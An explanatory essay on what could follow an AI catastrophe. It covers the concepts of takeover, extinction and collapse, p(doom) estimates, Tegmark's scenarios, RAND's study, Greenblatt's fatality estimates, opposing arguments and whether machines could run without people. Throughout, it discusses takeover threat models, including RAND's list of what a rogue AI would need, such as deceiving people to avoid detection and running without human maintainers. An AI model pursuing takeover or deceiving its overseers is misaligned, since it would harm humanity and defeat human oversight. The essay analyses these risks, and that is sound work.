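# What would follow an AI catastrophe, and how far anyone can reason about it

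## What could be left after an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event, or a slower process, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does harm on the scale of a civilisation. None has happened. In September 2026 the American news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot yet cause humanity to lose control. But Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

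In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish several routes to disaster: AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, people who use AI to do harm, organisations that fail to keep their systems safe, and competition that pushes developers into unsafe deployment. Much of the writing on the subject deals with these routes and how to block them. Separate questions concern the aftermath, including who would be alive, whether machines would keep working, whether survivors could rebuild, and whether any intelligence would persist.

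### The main terms

A *takeover* occurs when AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over human affairs. It may leave everyone alive. *Extinction* means that every human being is dead. A disaster that killed 99% of people would still leave about eighty million alive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a population too small to reproduce itself is not yet extinct, because concluding that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and the technology that remains.

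*Collapse* is the loss of industrial production, long-distance trade and large-scale government across the world, with some people still alive. *Recovery* is the return of a collapsed society to industrial technology. Global disruption does not imply collapse. Nor does collapse imply extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who claims that AI could end the species therefore has to name a mechanism that would reach the survivors too.

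The broadest term is *existential catastrophe*. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as the danger of an outcome that would either destroy all "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* quotes this definition. The term would cover a takeover that people survive but can never reverse, but normally not a collapse followed by recovery.

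Existential catastrophe is not the same as extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Extinction at the end of the longest span that physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions, so what matters is that extinction comes early. The word "permanent" is also a problem, since a society that has failed to recover after three hundred years may still recover in the next hundred.

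### The several meanings of "doom"

Public discussion often groups these outcomes together as p(doom), which Axios explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. According to the article, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It lists these estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy; around 20% from Elon Musk; 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for "a catastrophic outcome"; and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The list doesn't make clear whether the four men were estimating the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such numbers also lack a common method, since each rests on one person's judgement of questions such as how soon powerful AI will come and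 how hard it is to make safe.

How much the choice of event matters is easiest to see where one person has answered several versions of the question. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, did so in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his answers. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 20% to the death of most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. His p(doom) is therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, and none of the three is a probability of extinction, since "most humans" leaves some alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%, which is close to the largest of his figures and more than double the other two. (It lists Hinton at about 50% as well, far above the range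 in Axios.)

Journalism can widen the gap further. Christiano told a podcast that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline of the resulting article by Al-Sibai, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of the range and left out the possibility of survivors. Forecasting platforms are more careful, but they can still blur the difference between extinction and near-extinction, which is central to any study of the aftermath. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, showed a mean estimate of 5% in March 2026 for human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 of those 5 percentage points to AI.

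### Four possible results

We can sort the possible outcomes by whether any people survive and whether any working machines survive, which is more useful than calling them all "doom". Working machines here are AI systems that still run and can still act on the physical world.

| | Working machines remain | No working machines remain |
|---|---|---|
| **People remain** | People under machine control, or beside it | People alone, after a collapse |
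| **No people remain** | Machines alone | Neither |

The top left covers the widest range of lives. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines at one end an all-powerful AI that keeps a breeding population of humans much as people keep pandas, because they are interesting and take few resources to keep. At the other end, people live in their own zones, with an economy largely separate from that of the machines, and are rather better off than most people today. Even a comfortable population may have suffered a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one that stays numerous and prosperous but permanently loses any real influence over where civilisation goes. This could happen without a disaster, through a long series of decisions to delegate that were each reasonable at the time.

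If machines alone remain, the first issue is how long they would last. They would need to power, repair and replace themselves without human labour. Otherwise they would eventually fail too, leaving neither humans nor machines. The second issue is how to value this outcome. Under Bostrom's wording, a machine civilisation could count as "Earth-originating intelligent life", in which case the death of every human would not by itself annihilate such life. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential on the assumption that it also ends humanity's prospects, and they accept that anyone who regards successors as carrying those prospects forward would have to classify it differently. Tegmark thinks much depends on whether the machines are conscious. His worst case, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, is a universe of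 highly intelligent machines that experience nothing.

People would be left without AI if a catastrophe destroyed the machines along with the industry that supported them. An AI-assisted attack on power grids and communications could do this, and so could a war against AI systems that people won but lost their own infrastructure in fighting. The survivors would have their ability to work, their memories and some books, but it is unclear whether they could recover. The last possible result is that no intelligence at the human level or above remains on Earth. This could happen if an AI system helped someone release a pathogen that killed every human being, and the data centres then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations.

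The outcome of a catastrophe can change from one category to another over time. Tegmark suggests that even his scenario of peaceful coexistence between humans and machines might end in human extinction within a few millennia, because contented people have too few children. A claim about what is left therefore needs a date and an argument about what could still change, since two societies in the same condition may have very different chances of recovering.

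A third question is what state the biosphere would be in, and it applies to all four results. A disease specific to humans would leave forests, oceans and other animals much as they were, or better off. Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, a deliberately silly example of an AI with a trivial goal, is at the opposite extreme. It kills people to use their atoms, and would use everything else alive in the same way. Survivors of a collapse would need soil, fish and pollinating insects. If nobody survives, whether evolution continues depends on what other life remains. Only people in the care of machines might be able to live without a biosphere, by eating food that the machines make.

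### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The fifth chapter of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath", gives an early classification of how the race to build advanced AI might turn out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, summarises each outcome in one sentence. "Superintelligence" here means general intelligence far beyond the human level, and "uploads" are human minds running on computers. The right-hand column sorts the scenarios by the two questions above, which are not Tegmark's.

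| Scenario | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent AIs coexist under property rights | People and machines |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | People and machines |
| Egalitarian utopia | Robots make what people need, and nobody owns property | People and machines |
| Gatekeeper | One superintelligent AI acts only to stop anyone building another | People and machines |
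| Protector god | A hidden AI nudges events towards human happiness | People and machines |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligent AI and use its inventions | People and machines |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | People and machines |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research | People and machines |
| Conquerors | AI kills everyone | Machines alone |
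| Descendants | AIs replace humanity gently, with its blessing | Machines alone |
| Reversion | Society goes back to pre-technological life | People alone |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means before superintelligence exists | Neither |

Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in one cell, and most of those eight are not catastrophes. Even the benevolent dictator is not a takeover as defined above, because in Tegmark's account its builders hand over control on purpose. Tegmark argues that over billions of years, the two machines-only scenarios differ only in how the last human generations are treated and what they believe will follow. He adds that the beloved robot children of the Descendants scenario might just be playing along until their human parents have died happy.

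The right-hand half of the four-way table is nearly empty, and AI doesn't cause the outcome in either of its cells. In Reversion, people give up technology deliberately rather than losing it in a collapse. Self-destruction comes from nuclear war or engineered disease in a world that never builds superintelligence. The list omits an AI catastrophe that leaves scattered survivors among machines that no longer work, and one in which the AI kills everyone and then runs out of electricity.

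The gap follows from Tegmark's premise that AI would be so far ahead of humanity that a conflict would be, in his words, "not a battle but a slaughter". A system that capable would presumably secure its own power supply first. Weaker systems could still do enormous damage, by accident or in human hands, even if they couldn't keep running without people. For them, the two missing outcomes deserve at least as much attention as the Conquerors scenario. Innovation Vista's summary of the book groups the scenarios into those where superintelligence coexists with people, those where something prevents superintelligence, and those where humanity dies out and is replaced by AIs or by nothing. That grouping also leaves out a long, ragged human survival after a collapse.

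Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive, and he did not mean it as a forecast. He wanted readers to decide which future they prefer, and he put the question to the public in his *Superintelligence survey*, which reported on the first 14,866 people to respond. Later lists are longer but don't obviously fill the gap. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 26 futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results, and *60+ Possible Futures* starts from whether anyone builds human-level AI.

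### Putting probabilities together

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance of extinction given takeover is the share of takeover futures in which everyone dies. To get the overall chance of extinction, multiply that share by the chance of takeover, then add the routes that involve no takeover:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

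To use invented numbers, if the chance of takeover is 20% and the chance of extinction given takeover is 30%, then the chance of extinction through takeover is 6%. If AI also leads to extinction in 1% of the other 80% of futures, for instance through an engineered disease, that adds 0.8%, for a total of 6.8%.

The arithmetic does not require the events to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same rule for catastrophes in general and warn against dropping the second term unless one is prepared to claim that it is zero. In Christiano's figures, the second term accounts for 9 points of the 20% probability that most people die, from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism. The other 11 points come from takeover.

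The split also shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely, with a 10% chance of killing everyone if it happens, gets 6% from the first term. Someone who thinks takeover is only 10% likely, but with a 60% chance of killing everyone, also gets 6% and would expect a very different aftermath. Published estimates of the chance of extinction given takeover differ widely.

New evidence should change such numbers, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. The rule uses a *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and two *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Suppose the crew of an Antarctic research station lose radio contact with the entire outside world. Before the silence, they thought there was a 1% chance of a worldwide collapse that winter. A collapse would silence the radio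 90% of the time. Without a collapse, storms and broken equipment would silence it 2% of the time.

In 10,000 such winters, a collapse happens in 100, and the radio goes dead in 90 of those. It also goes dead in 198 of the 9,900 winters without a collapse. So the radio goes dead in 288 winters, and civilisation has fallen in 90 of them, or 31%. The crew should therefore raise their estimate of a collapse from 1% to 31%. They should be worried, though broken equipment or bad weather is still more likely. If silence were equally likely with or without a collapse, they would have no reason to change their estimate.

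### Who would be left to report

The crew can do this calculation because they are alive whether or not the hypothesis is true. The method fails if the hypothesis is human extinction rather than collapse. Anyone who notices the silence is proof that humanity still exists, so no human can ever have direct evidence of its extinction.

The central difficulty in reasoning about the aftermath is that an outcome can be reported only if people or machines are left to report it. People alone after a collapse could write an account, though perhaps without knowing what had happened on other continents. People under machine control might know only what the machines let them see. Machines alone might keep perfect records with no human to read them. If neither people nor machines were left, there would be no account.

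The same filter affects the historical record. People could not find in their own history a disaster that would have prevented their existence, a distortion of the record called the anthropic shadow. The filter also affects forecasting, because no one would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction.

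## Whether any people would be left alive

Whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe depends on means and motive. To cause extinction, an AI system would need a way to kill every human being, including people on remote islands and in isolated villages. It would also need a reason to do so, or at least no reason to stop them dying as a side effect of its other activities. Most of the argument among people who study AI takeover is about motive, but a research team has examined the means more systematically.

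### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought this might be true because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

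The hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

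The result for disease was less clear. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach those communities too. In his article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but in the report the team could neither determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

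Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. But the team concluded that deliberately mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The finding is therefore better evidence that human extinction is physically possible than that AI makes it more likely.

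RAND's team identified four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The fourth is necessary because society would collapse well before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep acting after that. Vermeer's team thought an attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. But Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

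Testing the three technologies separately probably makes extinction look harder to cause than it would be. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected in a published reply that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies that human researchers had thought of. This is a fair point about the limits of any such study, but it doesn't help estimate how much an unknown fourth technology would add.

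Its better objection concerns the order of events. Those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their future subjects. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, roughly one in 8,000, and the Netherlands surrendered. If an AI gained lasting control with comparably little violence and wanted humanity gone, it could then use any method and take as long as it liked.

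The reply removes some of RAND's constraints. An AI in secure control of the world would not have to hide its factories from inspectors, and isolated communities would have nobody to defend them. But the AI would still need a way to keep itself running without people and a reason to wipe them out. Once an AI had effectively all power, whether humanity survived would depend mainly on the AI's goals. RAND's findings therefore matter most for weaker systems and for people who use AI as a weapon, since both would be attacking a world that could fight back.

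### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to estimate deaths after a takeover. If AI takes over, he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. His numbers are judgements, but they are still useful because he shows how he combines them, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the result changes.

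His definitions affect the totals. He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their informed consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as death, or would become very different people. For example, he would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains to approve of it. People who agree to become uploads do not count as dead. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

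Greenblatt starts from the premise that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive. He then asks how likely each of three causes of death is to kill everyone.

The first cause is the takeover itself. Killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help the AI keep power afterwards. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. Less powerful systems are more dangerous here because they would have more to fear from survivors. But an AI might need human allies for a time, and mass killing would provoke resistance. Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, although a human ruler generally needs subjects and an AI might not. Greenblatt guesses that takeover would kill around 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone, provided that the second cause has not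 already done so.

That second cause is industrial expansion. AIs that wanted more energy and material might build until they had boiled the oceans or taken the biosphere apart, and people would die as a by-product. Here he sets out his reasoning in steps:

1. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive.
2. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough.
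3. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.
4. He gives perhaps a 30% chance to a much larger motive, which would usually overcome the obstacles in step 2. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%.
5. He adds a little more for the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly.

He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

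The third cause is active intent. AI training data contains a lot about humans, so an AI might end up with specific preferences about them, some of which could be fatal. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. He gives an 8% chance that many people die for this reason and a 4% chance that everyone does.

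| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| Active intent to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. (If the causes were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. The inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.) In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks that around 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people who die is then:

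0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

In a world of about eight billion people, that is roughly four billion deaths. But this is an average over very different futures, including some where nobody survives and some where nearly everybody does.

Other people have arrived at similar numbers. Christiano's figures imply that most people die in half of all takeovers (11 percentage points out of 22). A reply to AI researcher Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50% rather than 99%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because they come from a small circle of people who read one another's work.

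### How little it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt's estimate would be far higher if keeping humanity alive were a large burden on the AIs. He thinks it would mainly delay them, because they would have to pause their expansion while they built shelters and moved people into them, or else do more of their building away from Earth. He expects the shelters to delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

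Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are always passing out of reach, so an AI that delayed setting out by a month could reach slightly fewer of them. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Preserving the Earth as well would take more than sheltering people, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI with only a very weak motive to spare people might therefore shelter them but still destroy the Earth.

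Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, accepts that a superintelligence could spare people using very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines one that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. It would give up about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money unless he wants to, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would likewise have to want to spare the Earth. Greenblatt also thinks that AIs with no motive to spare people would kill them all, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AIs would have even a very weak motive.

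Greenblatt suggests two reasons an AI might keep people alive. It might care about them a little because of preferences it acquired in training, or someone else might reward it for keeping them alive. If it expected to meet alien civilisations, for instance, it might preserve humans in case some of the aliens valued them.

A stranger possibility is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Some physicists think that reality contains many branches with different histories. If they are right, people in a branch where AI turned out well might give an AI in their own world something it values, in return for mercy towards humans in ours. Greenblatt accepts that most such parties might have better uses for their resources, but sparing humans would take so few resources that a tiny fraction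 of these parties could be enough. The AI would also have to respond to such offers, which he doesn't take for granted. He relies on trade at least as much as on kindness, so his 85% depends heavily on ideas that nobody knows how to test.

He also lists ways in which a weak motive could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be competing so fiercely that any one that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never get round to it, just as people and companies are bad at doing small tasks that take few resources but have little to do with their main work.

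### Why slight concern might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares make the opposing case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AIs rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what an AI will want. An AI may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently once it is much more capable and has more options. Keeping people alive and flourishing is not the most efficient way to achieve most goals, so unless an AI specifically wants that, it will use the resources people need for something it prefers.

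*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to an AI that cares slightly about people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire a preference for human freedom just because the idea appears in its training data. Even if it did, they argue, its other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature might still, if they could, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make some changes to humanity first.

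Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that "caring about people" could mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the world to end. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They conclude that the right kind of concern is a narrow target that developers are unlikely to hit by rushing.

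This is a stronger argument against a good future than against human survival. In several of their examples, people are still alive, though they may be miserable or trapped. An AI needs a precise understanding of human wellbeing to make people flourish, but it may need much less to keep them alive. But the two authors go further and call even a small enclosure of happy humans unlikely. Their argument about editing people supports that claim, particularly if drastic editing counts as death, as it does for Greenblatt.

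A second objection concerns what it means to care slightly. Suppose that keeping people alive costs one billionth of everything an AI could ever reach, and that this comes to one whole galaxy. An AI could respond to that price in two ways:

- It might set aside a fixed share of its resources for things it cares about slightly. If the share for humans is more than a billionth, it spares them, however rich it becomes.
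- It might add up the total value of everything it could make. It then spares people only if they are worth more to it than whatever it could build from a hundred billion stars.

An AI of the second kind could prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical universe without them, and still kill everyone. Similarly, a shopper who likes peaches far more than apples spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, without setting aside 1% for apples.

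Greenblatt responds that he means the first kind of concern, which he says is common among humans. Even most people who believe in maximising total wellbeing would not exterminate the inhabitants of a planet to gain a galaxy, because they would give up so little by leaving them alone. His critics reply that humans evolved among other humans of similar strength, and learned to respect one another for reasons that may not apply to an AI.

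This is the premise the two sides disagree about. Greenblatt thinks training could quite easily leave an AI with some respect for the wishes of people who already exist, even if developers didn't try hard to instil it. Yudkowsky and Soares think such respect is a rare and specific trait, and that developers would get it only if they knew how to aim for it.

Much depends on this premise. In a comment published with Greenblatt's notes, one reader accepts the outline of the argument but can't put the chance of even slight concern above 10% to 15%. He gives about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches, and 5% to 10% to the various kinds of trade with aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15% and keep his estimate for the next step, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%.

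The commenter also points out that a takeover is itself evidence about the AI. Making an AI care about humans for their own sake would require a lot of successful work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. If that work had succeeded, there would probably have been no takeover. This is a strong argument against the AI caring a great deal about people, but a weaker one against it caring slightly, because an AI that cared a little about people could still take over to pursue something it cared about much more.

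If tiny motives can decide the outcome, tiny harmful ones matter too. An AI might have a slight wish to turn the Earth into an ideal nature reserve, or a more productive economy, with no people in either. Greenblatt answers that the AI could still keep people alive somewhere else while giving up very little.

Even the optimists do not expect people to regain control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the hopeful case that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity would have no reason to treat people badly. They could live extremely well and make their own decisions within the resources it allowed them. Soares, replying to Greenblatt, emphasised their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would, at best, leave humanity in something like the position of zoo animals. Both outcomes would be existential catastrophes as defined earlier, though neither would be extinction.

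### Whether people could pay for their own survival

Like aliens or people in other branches of reality, the people who had lost control might have something to offer in trade. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a superintelligence that cared only about acquiring wealth would often gain more by leaving people alive and productive than by taking everything.

The model covers three situations. If there are several superintelligences and people can move between them, each has a reason to treat people well enough that they don't leave. If there is only one, it gains from everything people produce in future, so it taxes them without ruining them, as a sensible autocrat would. If it has no long-term interest in humanity, people can still refuse to produce anything more for it, which gives it a reason to trade with them on credit instead of stealing from them.

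All three situations depend on people producing something that the AI can't get another way with fewer resources. Yudkowsky disputes this assumption using comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia can get the same food with 25 hours of labour and Sylvania with 45.

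But the calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing and keeps its land. It does not show that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from seizing its land and using it. Horses could still pull carts after cars became common, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them. People need food, space and sunlight, and a superintelligence might get more from those resources by using them directly.

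Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing for the period just after a takeover, when AIs might still need people to run mines, factories and power stations. That need could give people some protection while their work was worth more than their upkeep. But an AI that valued people only for their work would have no reason to spare them once robots could do it more cheaply.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

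Greenblatt's figures allow a substantial probability of a disaster that kills much but not all of humanity. In 2026 John Clark Levin, who generally thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, argued that this middle range is unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or near-extinction, for four reasons.

The first is that people would fight back desperately if they saw that machines were about to make the Earth uninhabitable. Either they would win, or the AI would decide to exterminate them so that they could not threaten it again. Levin sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and then lets the rest live.

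His second reason is that societies tend to withstand damage up to a point and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they have too many patients, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it. Levin expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence to behave the same way.

Third, he thinks that killing about half of humanity would require an unlikely combination of capability and intention. He compares it with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive.

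Levin's last reason is that a rogue AI might not be rational. He argues that when current systems defy their users, it is often because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. It would not compare what it would give up to keep humans alive with what it could gain from distant galaxies. Greenblatt includes irrational AIs in his 20% chance that a small motive to spare humans fails, but Levin gives the possibility more weight.

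Levin's overall forecast has three parts:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| A superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| It kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

These percentages cover all futures, not only those with a takeover, so they are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Much of the 63% presumably consists of futures in which AI never takes over. For takeovers alone, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. With an average that high, at most about 11% of takeovers can kill fewer than 1% of people. The forecast therefore has two peaks across all futures, but given a takeover, nearly all of the probability is on the deadly one. The 29% includes futures in which an AI keeps a few people alive, so it is not a probability of extinction.

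The argument that an AI would kill people to prevent resistance is persuasive if the AI is only slightly stronger than humanity, because it would have good cause to fear a counter-attack. The argument is weaker for an AI too powerful for people to threaten, or for one that gained control gradually and never needed a war. Such an AI might be just as secure after killing 30% of people, or none, as after killing 90%.

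The airliner comparison has a different problem. Passengers on a plane all hit the ground at once, whereas people are widely scattered. RAND's team found that the last, most isolated communities would be the hardest to kill. An attack could therefore kill 99.5% of humanity and still leave about forty million people alive. If no AI was keeping them, they would fit none of Levin's three categories.

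An outcome with forty million scattered survivors is more likely if the AI stops working before it has killed everyone. It would have killed most of the workers who generated its electricity and made its spare parts. Unless it had already replaced them with machines, it might not be able to go after the survivors.

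## Whether machines could keep running without people

An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations could keep going indefinitely only with *machine self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems and robots to power, repair and replace themselves without human labour. Today's systems are a long way from it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss when that might change. Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, though she says she doesn't know the real number.

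### What would fail, and how soon

Electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas plants stop when nobody delivers fuel, and a grid needs people to balance supply against demand and to mend lines after storms. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also points out that countless parts break and that factories have to make new ones. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, and guesses range from days to months. Hydroelectric and nuclear plants might keep generating for some weeks if the lines around them stayed up. An AI that controlled the grid's software could keep some power on for longer by cutting off empty cities and supplying one data centre from one plant.

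Data centres also need constant cooling. Processors switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a data centre whose cooling stopped would shut down within minutes or hours even if it still had power. Poor cooling damages processors over years. From 2012 to 2019, the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that also runs most AI. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the GPUs nearest the cold air survived best. Even within the lowest section, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions were still working after six years, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest.

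Data centres also need people to replace broken parts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large computing system with modern AI chips. It projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra hardware to cover GPU failures. A data centre with no technicians would use up that extra hardware and then lose capacity, probably over months or years. Its pumps, power supplies and network switches would also wear out.

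Chip factories would stop soon after their workers died, but this would not affect a running AI until its processors and spares wore out. Replacing them would be the hardest repair. AI Impacts describes the manufacture of advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step, and much of what they know is in their engineers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

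Mines could stay closed for longest, because abandoned cities would be full of steel, copper and aluminium that robots could collect. Mining is also only about 1% of economic output, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). But a small industry can still be indispensable. Cotra's essay on self-sufficient AI mentions the very pure quartz that goes into silicon wafers, which comes from specialised mines.

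### How long processors last

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported one to three years, citing an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Goedecke traces this lower figure to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor, probably from a service that pays insiders by the hour for interviews. As counterexamples, he notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

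*The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports a warning from a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates that GPUs can be worthless in as little as three years. But a working GPU loses its value because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If everyone who made newer ones were dead, an old GPU would be worth running until it broke.

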